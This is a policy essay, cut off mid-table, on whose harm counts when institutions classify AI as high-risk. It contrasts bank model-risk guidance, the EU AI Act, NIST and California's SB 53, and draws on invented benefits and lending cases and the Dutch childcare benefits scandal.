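# Whose harm counts when institutions define high-risk AI

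## What a high-risk label does, and three answers to whose harm counts

Governments, financial supervisors, public agencies and AI companies sort AI systems by risk and impose stricter duties on the riskiest ones. A high-risk classification is the decision to place a system in that top group, whatever name the rule gives it. Rules define risk differently, and much of the difference is in whose losses they count: those of the organisation using the system, the people its output affects, or a whole society in a disaster.

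Suppose a benefits agency buys software to screen 100,000 claims a year, and the software flags 2,000 of them for investigation. Investigators find fraud in 500 cases and recover $3,000 in each, or $1.5 million in total. The 2,000 investigations cost $400,000 in staff time. For the agency's finance office, the tool brings in $1.1 million a year, and if it broke, the agency would go back to selecting claims by hand. The other 1,500 claimants did nothing wrong, but the agency stops paying them while it investigates. One of them goes eight weeks without income, falls behind on the rent and never learns what was suspicious about the claim. A third person, who assesses the risk of national catastrophes, sees no way for the tool to kill large numbers of people or bring down a power grid, and gives it the lowest priority. The finance office, the claimant and the risk assessor could agree on every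 fact about the software and still disagree about whether it is high-risk.

Under AI rules, the company that developed the software and sells it under its own name is the provider, and the agency is the deployer. The claimant is an affected person, which means anyone a system's output affects, whether or not they use the system or know of it.

### What follows from the label

A high-risk label requires somebody to do work on a system that they could otherwise skip. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, a research centre at Columbia University, scholars compared several AI governance frameworks from the United States, Britain and the EU. They found much the same tools throughout: impact assessments, audits, registration and monitoring after release. The frameworks also add newer techniques, including adversarial testing (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), documentation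 of models and data, explanations for affected people, and a human to fall back on.

For the benefits tool, testing before launch would let the agency estimate how many flags are wrong and whether the wrong ones fall mostly on one group of claimants. Documentation would record the data and design choices so that an auditor or a judge could read them later. Human review would have a caseworker check a flag before payment is stopped. Registration would at least let outsiders know the tool exists.

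Some labels also limit release. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, and its opening chapter, NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), covers systems that are already causing severe harm or that present catastrophic risks. Work on them, in NIST's words, "should cease in a safe manner until risks can be sufficiently managed". Milder limits are possible too. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises US national banks, suggests in a framework for its examiners that uses with higher consequences may call for less autonomy, more direct human oversight and more independent validation. The OCC (2026) grades by consequence rather than by sophistication: a simple rules-based program that can start payments may pose more risk than an advanced model that only helps with internal drafts. (The document speaks of "Super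 Intelligence", the term US agencies have adopted for AI since an executive order of October 2026.)

Without the label, most of this work becomes optional. The European Parliament's research briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026) says the EU's AI Act leaves systems with minimal or no risk unregulated. General law still applies to these systems, and a claimant might appeal the stopped payment under ordinary welfare rules. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official overview of the law, says older legislation gives some protection but not enough, because people often cannot find out why an AI system reached a decision. In one of its examples, which is close to the invented case, it may be hard to tell whether an applicant for a public benefit has been unfairly disadvantaged.

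A missing label can also perpetuate itself. If nobody has to test the benefits tool, nobody counts the 1,500 wrong flags, and the agency will find no record of a problem when it next reviews the classification. NIST warns that failure to measure a system's risk is not evidence that the risk is low.

There are good reasons not to label every system high-risk. Testing and review take money and staff time, and NIST argues that an organisation which tries to eliminate all risk will waste scarce resources and be unable to prioritise the worst problems. A label also does nothing until the duties attached to it take effect. The EU has already written its high-risk categories into law, but the European Parliament says the rules will start in December 2027 for one set of systems and August 2028 for the other.

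### Harm and risk

Harm is a loss or injury that someone suffers, whether physical, financial, psychological or to their rights. Risk is the chance of a harm combined with how severe it would be. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) defines risk in nearly the same way, as a function of the magnitude and likelihood of harm. NIST does not specify the function. The simplest choice is to multiply, so that a probability *p* of a loss of size *h* gives an expected loss of *p* × *h*.

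An honest claimant in the invented case has about a 1.5% chance per year of a wrong flag (1,500 out of roughly 99,500). If benefits are $250 a week, each wrong flag holds back $2,000 over eight weeks, and the 1,500 claimants together go without $3 million. The agency pays the arrears once it clears them, so the $3 million nets to zero in its accounts, and the claimants' late fees, loans and eviction notices never appear there. The finance office and the claimant can use the same formula with the same *p* but count different people's losses as *h*, because the formula doesn't specify whose losses to use. Every definition of risk therefore has to specify whose harm it counts, or whoever fills in the form will decide.

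People who write about AI often blur harm and risk. In *Risks vs. Harms*, Pownall and Kanayama (2025) cite a Microsoft taxonomy that lists "inadequate fail-safes" as a harm. A missing fail-safe is a hazard, a condition that could lead to harm later. Pownall and Kanayama argue that the confusion suits companies, which can discuss speculative risks in public to draw attention away from damage their products have already done. Their opinion piece gives little evidence about what companies intend. Coleman, Baldridge and Sandhu, in *The terminology of AI regulation*, would put more weight on risk, since regulators have often acted only after people were hurt and attention to risk could prevent that.

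These two positions are easy to reconcile when lower risk leads to less harm, but sometimes it doesn't. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay gives the example of Hurricane Katrina. Treating the failed levee as the hazard led to a $14.5 billion flood control system, but weakened public services and other deteriorating infrastructure had also contributed to nearly 1,400 deaths. The benefits agency could make the same mistake. A better model might reduce the number of people wrongly flagged from 1,500 to 1,000, which would look good in a test report but still leave 1,000 people without income. If the agency kept paying claimants during investigations, it would remove most of the harm without changing the model.

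### Three kinds of definition

Under an institution-centred definition, the assessor grades a system by how much its failure would harm the organisation using it. The clearest example is in banking, where the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which three US regulators issued in April 2026, defines model risk as "the potential for adverse financial consequences associated with models". Bank supervisors have a reason to see risk this way, since their job is to keep banks sound and a bank that fails loses many other people's money.

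A person-centred definition is based on how a system could harm individuals' health, safety, rights or opportunities. In the European Commission's summary of the AI Act, the high-risk category includes uses that can pose "serious risks to health, safety or fundamental rights", including some that govern access to public services. The person at risk usually has no say in whether the system is used. A benefits claimant, for example, did not buy the agency's software and cannot switch to another agency.

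Catastrophe-centred definitions classify a model by whether it could contribute to very large harm. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most capable AI models, defines catastrophic risk by "the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people", or by more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The full text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), shows that the legislature was concerned about AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, and did not want to burden smaller companies behind the frontier. The argument for a separate category is that compensating people afterwards works badly for losses this large. This approach also means that the law does not cover the benefits tool, however many claimants go without income.

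The three kinds of definition differ in what they grade as well as in whose loss they count. A bank grades a model by its role in the bank's business, so the same model can matter a great deal at one bank and hardly at all at another. The EU's high-risk category depends mainly on what a system is used for. Catastrophe-centred rules depend on what a model can do, which developers can examine before anyone has a use for it.

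Few documents stick to one kind. The AI Act itself, as the European Parliament describes it, regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose and general-purpose models according to their capabilities. NIST's framework goes further and puts all the victims into a single scheme, with NIST grouping potential harms under people, organisations and ecosystems. The items under each heading, which *Framing AI risks* reproduces as text, include the following:

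| Group | Examples of harm |
|---|---|
| People | loss of civil liberties, rights or safety; discrimination against a group; harm to society |
| Organisations | disrupted business operations, security breaches, monetary loss, damaged reputation |
| Ecosystems | harm to the global financial system, supply chains or the natural environment |

The groups do not exactly match the three definitions. Harm to an ecosystem, for example, need not be catastrophic. The scheme does make claimants harder to overlook, and NIST adds that the communities a system may harm are not always its direct users. But the scheme does not rank the groups, so an organisation can list all three, give most of its attention to the second, and still say it follows the framework.

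NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026) describes risk differently, for a different audience. It announces a draft guide to technology risk, including AI, that would help organisations express risk in "financial, mission, and reputational terms" so that executives can compare it with their other risks. On those terms, the 1,500 claimants would matter to the agency handling their claims if helping people like them is part of its mission, or if press coverage damaged its reputation.

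### Six questions to put to a definition

The same questions can be put to a bank's policy, a statute or a company's safety framework:

1. Whose loss counts? A text may name several groups and still give weight to only one.
2. What triggers the label? It may be the money at stake, a place on a list of uses, or a consequential decision, meaning one about a person's access to something important such as a job, credit, health care or benefits. For the most capable models it is often a capability threshold, a level of ability at which the developer's own framework requires stronger safeguards.
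3. Who decides whether a particular system meets the trigger? It could be the provider, the deployer, a regulator or a court.
4. How do they measure harm? They often rely on a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the thing they care about. NIST cautions that "development of metrics is often an institutional endeavor" and that the result may reflect factors unrelated to the impact itself. The benefits agency might well count money recovered, because it already has that number.
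5. What is exempt? AGORA's text of SB 53 excludes, among other things, risk from lawful activity of the federal government and from information that is already public in a substantially similar form.
6. Who can contest the result? A claimant may be able to appeal against a stopped payment and yet have no way to argue that the agency should have classified the tool as high-risk in the first place.

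### Who writes a definition and who applies it

The third question is easy to overlook because the body that writes a definition is often not the one that applies it. A parliament can write a thoroughly person-centred definition and then let the benefits agency decide whether its own tool qualifies. The agency knows that a high-risk label would add cost and delay to a tool that earns it $1.1 million a year. Even if its staff are honest, they will find it easier to believe that the tool only "supports" investigators than that it takes away people's income.

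According to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, this arrangement is usual. Even for high-risk systems, the AI Act largely leaves providers to evaluate their own risks, and it requires outside evaluation mainly where AI is a product or a safety component of one. California's legislature fixed the number of casualties in SB 53, but each large developer sets its own thresholds for judging whether a model could cause them.

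The essay cites Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, who wrote in 2009 that firms lack independence, are weak on normative expertise and represent few people beyond their economic stakeholders. It also draws on Kenneth Bamberger's work, which shows that routines built for efficiency can filter out the information about risk that a regulator wants. But Cary Coglianese and Colton Crum, among others, see self-assessment as the only realistic strategy, because companies have far more expertise and resources than governments do. The essay accepts that regulators need this expertise but denies that it is enough. That seems right for the benefits agency, which understands its own data better than any outsider but has no special insight into what eight weeks without income does to a household.

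NIST's definition of risk tolerance shows the conflict of interest. NIST defines it as an organisation's readiness to bear risk to achieve its objectives, and says the organisation should set a reasonable level for itself where no outside guideline exists. This works well when the organisation bears the loss. But NIST also writes that residual risk, the risk left after an organisation has taken its planned measures, falls directly on end users and affected communities. The benefits agency would then be choosing how much risk its claimants should tolerate.

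The bodies that write definitions are themselves under pressure. NIST is revising its *AI RMF 1.0* (2023), which now carries a notice that the White House, in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, told the agency to eliminate references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change. Depending on how NIST does this, organisations that follow the framework may find less in it about harm to groups and the environment.

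Some rules narrow the discretion of whoever applies them. Under US federal guidance from the Biden administration, agencies test their own systems but do not choose which broad risks to consider, and the Trump administration kept this arrangement. The guidance also recommends that the staff who test a system be separate from those who build or deploy it. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay goes further and proposes involving outsiders with relevant expertise, including in deciding where to intervene. For the benefits tool, that might mean a welfare-rights adviser could ask before launch why the payments have to stop at all.

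## US bank guidance on model risk

Banks use statistical models to approve loans, value investments and calculate how much capital they need to absorb losses. Before the 2008 financial crisis, many relied on models that underestimated how much losses would coincide in a severe downturn. According to *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026), an opinion piece in American Banker, weak governance of those models contributed significantly to the losses that followed, because too few independent people challenged the results.

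In April 2011, the Federal Reserve and the OCC jointly issued *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 11-7). On 17 April 2026, the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2). Neither document has a category named "high-risk". Both advise banks to focus testing and review on the most material models, meaning those that matter most to the bank, so a high materiality grade serves as a high-risk label.

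### Whose consequences count

The 2011 guidance from the Federal Reserve and the OCC treats model risk mainly as a risk to the bank. It describes model risk as the "adverse consequences" that could follow when people act on a model's wrong results or misuse its correct ones. That description could cover someone who loses a mortgage because of a faulty model, but the agencies listed only consequences for the bank: financial loss, poor business and strategic decisions, or "damage to a bank's reputation". They also wanted the most rigorous controls where a model's failure would do particular harm to the bank's financial condition, and they wrote that model risk is "ultimately borne by the bank as a whole".

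The OCC (2011) included reputational damage in what it called the "essence" of model risk. Customers' losses could therefore count to the extent that they hurt the bank's reputation, for example if newspapers reported that its model was turning away reliable borrowers. Those losses no longer count in this way. The Federal Reserve announced on 23 June 2025 that its bank examinations would no longer cover reputational risk, and SR 26-2 does not mention reputation.

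The new definition is also narrower, since it covers only "adverse financial consequences". It still leaves open whose consequences count, and an applicant who has to borrow elsewhere at a higher rate has suffered one too. The rest of the text shows that the Federal Reserve and its partners mean the bank's finances. They measure a model's importance by its effect on the bank's business decisions, and they make each bank responsible for managing the risks it faces. They also point out that similar models at two banks may present different risks. That is true of the banks' losses, but a person wrongly refused a $2,000 loan loses about the same at either bank. The text mentions clients only once, in a list of things that might change and make a model less accurate. In both the 2011 and the 2026 texts, the people "affected by model outcomes" are the bank's own business managers.

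SR 26-2's opening list of bad outcomes ends with "among other types of risk events", so a bank could include harm to customers, but the grading method does not require it to.

### How a bank grades a model

The agencies give banks a series of judgements to make, with no formula for combining them:

1. **Inherent risk** depends on the model itself: its complexity, the assumptions behind it, the quality of its inputs and the limits of its data. A complicated model that relies on many critical assumptions has more of it.
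2. **Exposure** is how significant the model's output is to the bank's business decisions. Banks can measure it in numbers, and the agencies' example is the size of the portfolio.
3. **Purpose** is a qualitative judgement about what the model is for. Models that help the bank meet regulatory requirements or manage its financial risks generally rank higher.
4. **Materiality** is exposure and purpose taken together.
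5. **Overall model risk** is inherent risk seen in the context of materiality.

The grade determines how much work the bank does. Highly material models should get "more comprehensive and rigorous oversight". If the bank considers a model immaterial, it can limit itself to recording that the model exists, monitoring its performance and watching for changes that could make it material. The bank judges materiality by exposure and purpose alone, so even a complex model can be classed as immaterial.

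A good model can still be risky if people misuse it. The agencies ask banks to look at models together as well as individually, since several may share the same faulty data or assumption. These precautions are useful, but they too concern what could go wrong for the bank.

### Two loan portfolios

A hypothetical bank with $150 billion in assets uses one model to estimate losses on $40 billion of loans to 500 large companies. The results also help determine how much capital regulators require the bank to hold. A second model approves or refuses personal loans averaging $2,000. In a year, 60,000 people apply and the model approves 50,000, for a portfolio of $100 million. Of the 10,000 people it refuses, 3,000 would have repaid.

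| | Corporate model | Small-loan model |
|---|---|---|
| Portfolio | $40 billion | $100 million |
| Borrowers or applicants | 500 companies | 60,000 people |
| Effect of a plausible error on the bank | $200 million in unexpected losses | $300,000 in lost profit |
| Rank by materiality | first | second |
| People it could wrongly refuse | few, if any | thousands |
| Rank by people wrongly refused | second | first |

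The $200 million figure holds if the corporate model underestimates losses by half a percentage point, and the $300,000 figure holds if the bank would have made $100 on each of the 3,000 good loans it turned down. The corporate model's exposure is 400 times the other model's. It also ranks higher by purpose because it is used in the capital calculation, though that difference is less clear, since a model that screens out bad borrowers also helps manage financial risk.

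Suppose each of the 3,000 people borrows the money elsewhere at an interest rate 24 percentage points higher. Each pays about $480 more over a year, or $1.44 million between them, nearly five times what the mistake costs the bank. Yet adding this sum to the bank's own loss would not change the ranking, because $200 million is still far larger. The small-loan model comes first only if the assessor counts people, or asks what $480 means to somebody who needed to borrow $2,000. (The corporate model can hurt individuals as well, for instance if a company that loses its credit lays off staff.)

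The bank has good reason to worry most about the corporate model, but giving the other model a low grade could leave harm to applicants undetected. Under SR 26-2, the bank could decide that a $100 million portfolio is immaterial and only monitor the model's performance. It would then compare predictions with repayments, but only the people it approved have loans to repay. The default rate could be low even while the model was refusing thousands of reliable applicants.

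SR 11-7 gave banks somewhat more help than the 2026 text in noticing when they had refused people they should have lent to. In it, the Federal Reserve and the OCC warned in 2011 that a model's users may wrongly think it carries little risk just because its results "appear favorable to the institution". They also suggested benchmarking credit models against retail credit bureau data, which a bank could use to find out whether the people it refused went on to repay other lenders. The 2026 text has neither the warning nor the suggestion. The EU AI Act instead lists scoring people's creditworthiness as a high-risk use, however small the portfolio.

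### Which banks and models are in scope

The agencies expect SR 26-2 to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The law firm Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) puts the earlier figure at $1 billion. Both figures measure the size of the bank, which makes no difference to an applicant who is refused a loan. A smaller bank may still find the guidance relevant if it uses many complex models or does business beyond ordinary community banking.

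The guidance now defines a "model" as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theory. This excludes simple arithmetic, which was enough to produce false welfare debts in Australia, and deterministic rule-based processes that don't apply such theory. If the invented bank replaced its small-loan model with a manager's rule of thumb, such as refusing anyone who has lived at their address for less than two years, it might turn away many of the same people without using a model as the guidance defines it.

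Generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with some independence) are also outside the scope, because the agencies consider them "novel and rapidly evolving". Other kinds of AI remain covered, and banks are supposed to choose suitable controls for anything the guidance doesn't cover. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the guidance, announced plans to ask for information on how banks use AI. American Banker's contributor thinks the regulators were right to remove a framework that did not fit language models but wrong not to replace it. The OCC's later framework for examiners, which grades by consequence, fills part of the gap.

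Even a bank within the guidance's scope may depart from it. The Federal Reserve and its partners write that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism". In a footnote, they keep the power to act on violations of law and on unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk. They could therefore still act against a bank over a model that endangered the bank or broke fair-lending law, but not merely because it graded the small-loan model carelessly.

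Orrick reports complaints that examiners had applied the 2011 guidance, SR 11-7, more rigidly than its writers intended, especially at community banks, and that banks had spent heavily on fixed validation cycles and paperwork. These complaints supported loosening the rules, but the agencies also cut detailed guidance on reviewers' independence. SR 11-7 had covered keeping a model's reviewers separate from its developers, paying reviewers in ways that encouraged criticism and giving them authority to challenge the business. SR 26-2 still calls for independent challenge, but says the quality of a validation depends on its rigour rather than on organisational structure. The OCC also withdrew its 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models, including an appendix on compliance issues.

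### The argument that other laws protect the customer

A bank supervisor could reply that this criticism targets the wrong document. Model risk guidance exists to keep banks solvent, while fair-lending and consumer laws exist to protect borrowers, and each has its own specialists. If examiners had to weigh every customer's loss alongside the bank's, they might give less attention to the $40 billion portfolio, and a bank failure would hurt far more people than a bad small-loan model. The footnote about violations of law fits this division of labour.

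Bank guidance can reasonably define risk by harm to the institution, but only if other laws cover the harms it leaves out. One of the most relevant US laws changed within days of SR 26-2.

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, which Congress widened in 1976, forbids lenders to discriminate by race, religion, sex, age and several other characteristics. Its detailed rules are in Regulation B, which for decades included an "effects test". The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), an advocacy group, traces the test back to 1977 in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*. Under the test, a borrower could challenge a neutral-looking practice for its disparate impact, meaning that it fell more heavily on a protected group, without proving that anybody intended to discriminate. The lender could defend the practice by showing a legitimate business reason. The official commentary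 specifically mentioned credit scoring systems, whose neutral factors could be open to challenge.

On 22 April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, removed the regulation's disparate-impact test, effective 21 July. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) provides that the Act "does not authorize disparate-impact liability". The agency had already changed its practice. *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), a summary by the law firm Venable, reports that the agency told Congress in the spring that it had stopped using disparate impact in supervision and enforcement and was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination.

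Suppose 10,000 of the invented bank's 50,000 creditworthy applicants are Black, and the model refuses 1,000 of them, or 10%. It refuses 2,000 of the other 40,000, or 5%. The model isn't given anyone's race, and the gap comes from an input such as time at the current address. Under the old test, the 1,000 Black applicants could have challenged the model, and the bank would have had to justify the input. Now they would need evidence such as an email showing that a manager chose the input because it screened out Black applicants. Software trained on past repayments can produce the same gap without anyone writing such an email.

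In Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule*, Brad Lipton, a former top CFPB official, calls the rule "an open invitation" for big banks and technology firms to discriminate by race. That goes too far, since intentional discrimination is still illegal, but intent is often the hardest thing to prove in automated lending.

### What protection remains

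The CFPB bases its case on the statute's wording. The Supreme Court has allowed disparate-impact claims under some laws, including the Fair Housing Act in 2015, but has never ruled on whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act allows them. That Act lacks the references to effects found in those other laws. The opposing argument relies on the legislative history, in which a 1976 Senate report said that courts and agencies were "free to look at the effects of a creditor's practices". Neither argument depends much on whether scoring models produce unequal results, so better evidence about the models is unlikely to settle the dispute.

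Two lawsuits are challenging the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations filed the first in Washington in May 2026. According to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), a legal blog, they did not ask the court to suspend the rule during the case, and the parties will be filing arguments until 12 January 2027. The blog predicts an appeal whoever wins and says the Supreme Court may well side with the agency. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed the second lawsuit on 29 October. In *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from NCLC, which represents the plaintiffs, NCLC's director of racial justice advocacy says that credit discrimination persists "in new and disguised ways in the age of AI-enhanced financial products". The release gives figures on unequal lending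 in general but no example of an AI product that discriminated.

Mortgage applicants have kept more protection than other borrowers. According to *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (Consumer Finance Monitor, 2026), disparate-impact claims were still available for home loans under the Fair Housing Act as of May 2026, and state laws were unaffected. The federal gap is in credit cards, car finance, personal loans and some small business credit. The invented bank's small loans fall within this gap.

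State law could fill the gap in places. In December 2025, New Jersey adopted a detailed disparate-impact rule that covers home lending among other areas, and state officials have reportedly said that its provisions on automated decision tools apply to lending. The Mortgage Bankers Association sued to block the rule on 3 September 2026. According to *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule* (Romero, 2026), the association argues that the safest way for lenders to avoid liability would be to take race into account, which federal law forbids. It also objects that challengers could rely on census figures instead of a lender's own applicants. That objection has some force because a lender does not control who lives in a state, but it is weaker in the invented case, which compares the bank's own creditworthy applicants. The bank in that case could also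 look for an input that predicts repayment equally well with a smaller gap.

The CFPB's ability to enforce what remains has also been in doubt, because the administration tried in 2025 to halt the agency's funding. *Another judge rejects Trump's attempt to halt CFPB funding* (Berry, 2026) reports a ruling that the attempt was unlawful and unconstitutional, after two other judges had ruled similarly. These rulings protect the agency's budget but do not require it to look for disparate impact.

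Even the old effects test would not have helped most of the people the hypothetical model wrongly refuses. The other 2,000, who belong to no disadvantaged group, were just as creditworthy and lost the same $480 each. But a lender that refuses them by mistake is not discriminating against them, and fair-lending law was never meant to compensate them.

The change to Regulation B also affects how the bank grades its own model. Under SR 26-2, the cost of a lawsuit over the 1,000 refusals would be an adverse financial consequence. While the effects test was in force, a prudent bank therefore had reason to examine the small-loan model more closely than the size of its $100 million portfolio alone would justify. A claim is now less likely to succeed, so the model poses less model risk even though it makes the same refusals.

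## Welfare fraud detection in the Netherlands and Australia

A welfare agency that wrongly accuses an honest claimant may collect money as a result, whereas a bank that wrongly refuses a good borrower loses a little profit. The agency will record that money as a successful recovery unless the claimant appeals and wins. In the 2010s, the Netherlands and Australia both tried to recover overpaid benefits and demanded money from large numbers of people who owed little or nothing. The Dutch tax authority used a machine-learning model alongside other methods, while the Australian system did little more than divide a person's annual pay by 26 to estimate their fortnightly income.

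### The Dutch risk model

Dutch parents can claim a benefit that covers part of the cost of childcare, and lower-income families get more. The tax authority pays it in advance and checks afterwards whether the parents were entitled to it. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, a system for detecting benefit fraud early went into use in 2013.

Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes the system's risk classification model, which scored applications by their "risk of inaccuracy". A forged invoice and a miscounted hour of childcare both make an application inaccurate, so a high score was not a prediction of fraud. The model was also self-learning, so it could change how it worked based on experience without a programmer specifying each change.

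Accounts of the system's inputs differ. The press report lists dual nationality and low income as risk indicators. DutchNews.nl (2021) reported that Amnesty's researchers found a category that recorded only "Dutch citizenship: yes/no". A parent with both a Dutch and a Moroccan passport would stand out if the system recorded dual nationality, but not if it recorded only whether someone was a Dutch citizen.

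The Dutch data protection authority investigated the tax authority's use of nationality data more widely. In 2018 the tax authority still held dual-nationality records on 1.4 million people, which it should have deleted in 2014, according to NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020). Officials had used nationality data to look for organised fraud and to classify applications automatically, according to a summary of the regulator's later decision in Enforcement Tracker, a database of privacy fines. The regulator found that they needed it for neither purpose.

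Because poorer families receive larger benefits, errors in their claims cost the treasury more, which gives an agency a financial reason to check their claims first. These families also have the least money to fall back on if the payments stop.

A high score sent the application to an official for manual review. Amnesty found that the official received no explanation of the score, and so could not tell whether it came from an implausible number of childcare hours or from the applicant's citizenship. The authority could ask for years of contracts, invoices and bank statements, and it often stopped paying in the meantime. Parents who could no longer afford childcare had to choose between going into debt and giving up work.

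### How a small error became a large debt

Parents had to pay part of the childcare bill themselves. If they could not prove they had paid their full share, the authority decided they had no right to any benefit for that year and reclaimed all of it. The Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, accepted this reading of the law until October 2019.

Suppose a year of childcare costs €15,000, of which the benefit covers €13,500 and the parent must pay €1,500. The parent can prove payments of only €1,300. A proportionate rule would reduce the benefit by the share of the bill left unproven, €200 out of €15,000, and the parent would repay €180. Under the all-or-nothing rule, the parent had to repay the full €13,500, which is 75 times as much.

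Dutch officials could record that a parent had acted with intent or gross negligence. Parents with that label could not get an ordinary payment plan based on what they could afford. A missing receipt could therefore lead to a demand to repay a full year's benefit, followed by seizure of wages or belongings.

### What the families lost and what the state has paid

The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in January 2021, and its successors are still compensating the victims. Most of the figures below come from the finance ministry's progress report, *Voortgangsrapportage Hersteloperatie Toeslagen* (Ministerie van Financiën, 2026), and the minister's written answers to parliament in *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (Tweede Kamer, 2026).

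| | Latest figure |
|---|---|
| Parents who applied for compensation | 69,577 |
| Parents recognised as victims | 43,753 |
| Average basic award per recognised parent | €40,418 |
| Children known to the compensation scheme | 122,715 |
| Victims' children taken into care, 2015 to June 2022 | 2,090 |
| Fines from the data protection authority | €6.45 million |
| Total spending on redress to the end of 2025 | about €6.9 billion |

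Under the basic award, parents get back the benefit they wrongly lost, plus damages of a quarter of that sum and €500 for each half-year the problems lasted. The total is at least €30,000, which is what about 60% of recognised parents received. More than 20,000 have asked for further compensation for losses such as a home or a job. By October 2026 the budget for the whole operation was approaching €12 billion, according to NPO Radio 1's *Staatssecretaris toeslagenaffaire Palmen wil zichzelf overbodig maken*, and the government hoped to finish by the end of 2027.

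Even people the state had agreed to help struggled to get a decision from it. Officials initially did not recognise 14,805 parents as victims, but did so after a fuller assessment. Courts have ordered the compensation agency 17,937 times to decide a case by a fixed date, and the agency missed 14,083 of those deadlines.

The number of victims is also disputed. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC, citing seven people close to the assessments, reported that the ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims (Hart van Nederland, *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen*, 2026). The state secretary rejected this in a letter to parliament (Ministerie van Financiën, *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën*, 2026). She wrote that old postal records show that the authority sent a standard letter, but not whether or how the parent replied.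 She will not reopen the assessments, so the number is likely to remain unsettled.

The figure for children in care also counts every removal among victims' children, whatever the reason, so it does not show how many removals the scandal caused. The first statistical study, which could include only some of the recognised parents, found that victims' families often had child protection measures but found no evidence that the scandal had made such measures more common. An official commission later interviewed families and studied case files. Its report, *Erfenis van onrecht* (Commissie Toeslagen en Uithuisplaatsingen, 2025), concluded that the unjust demands had played a large part in the families' problems and so in the removals. Both findings can be right, since debt may have pushed some families into crisis without producing a detectable difference in the partial data.

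Some of those families are still waiting for answers. The government had promised to review every removal file, but EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026) reported in September that the review would not go ahead for now. In November a court in The Hague found the state liable for harm to the children of one victim. In *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag* (van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti, 2026), three members of parliament asked the government about the ruling.

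The data protection authority imposed a €2.75 million privacy fine over nationality data in its *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2021). In April 2022 it added a €3.7 million fine over a blacklist of suspected fraudsters, in a second decision with the same title (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2022). The blacklist was separate from the risk model and held data on 270,000 people, according to Techzine's *AP fines Dutch tax administration for ‘unprecedented’ GDPR violation*. Together the fines come to less than a thousandth of what the state has spent on redress, and they only moved money from one part of the state to another.

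### The model, the law and the officials

Amnesty International is the model's best-known critic. Its FAQ about the study, *Veelgestelde vragen over het rapport Xenofobe Machines* (2021), describes the model as a small but important part of the scandal that had received too little attention.

The compensation rules point the same way. To decide whether the authority treated a parent with prejudice, assessors look at five things:

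- whether officials stopped the benefit without assessing the individual case;
- whether they demanded too wide a range of documents;
- whether they ran a "zero tolerance" investigation;
- whether they failed to ask for information that they could see was missing;
- whether they refused or cut the benefit over the slightest irregularity.

All five concern what officials did, and a parent can meet any of them without ever having a high score. In 2014, for example, officials stopped payments to more than 200 families because they suspected the childminding agency the families used.

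Removing one cause at a time gives a rough idea of how much each contributed. Without the model, but under the same all-or-nothing rule, officials would have chosen parents in some other way and sent them the same €13,500 bills. With the model but a proportionate rule, the parent in the example would have faced an unpleasant check and a bill for €180. Most of the severity therefore came from the law and the people enforcing it. The model mainly helped decide which parents officials investigated, and that choice could be discriminatory even when little money was at stake.

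Officials also discriminated without using a model. WTOP's *Record fine for Dutch tax office over personal data list* (2022) reports that an internal investigation found tax staff had instructions to treat nationality and appearance as signs of possible fraud. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights has ruled on 31 complaints by parents against the benefits service, finding indirect racial discrimination in 27, direct discrimination in one and none in three.

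In 2017 Sandra Palmen, then a legal specialist at the authority, advised that it had treated a group of parents wrongly and should compensate them. Her superiors did not act on the advice. She is now the state secretary in charge of redress.

### Two accounts of the same tool

In this system, "risk" meant risk to the treasury. The authority graded every application by the chance of overpayment and labelled parents high-risk on that basis. It had no comparable grade for the chance of wrongly taking money from a parent, and it did not label the model itself high-risk.

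A hypothetical agency pays benefits to 100,000 people, of whom 2,000 (2%) commit fraud. Its tool flags 5,000 claimants, of whom 1,000 are guilty and 4,000 are innocent. The tool misses the other 1,000 fraudsters.

A flagged claimant has an 80% chance of being innocent. Honest claimants outnumber fraudsters by 49 to 1, so even a small error rate among them produces more wrong flags than right ones. The agency can truthfully describe the same performance in more favorable terms. It can say that the tool is 95% accurate, because it is right about 95,000 of the 100,000 claimants, although a tool that flagged nobody would be 98% accurate. It can also say that the tool wrongly flags only about 4% of honest claimants, or that it catches ten times as many fraudsters as 5,000 random checks, which would catch only about 100.

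Suppose the agency recovers €6,000 from each of the 1,000 fraudsters and spends €300 on each investigation. It also suspends payments of €800 a month for three months while it investigates.

| | The agency's account | The 4,000 wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
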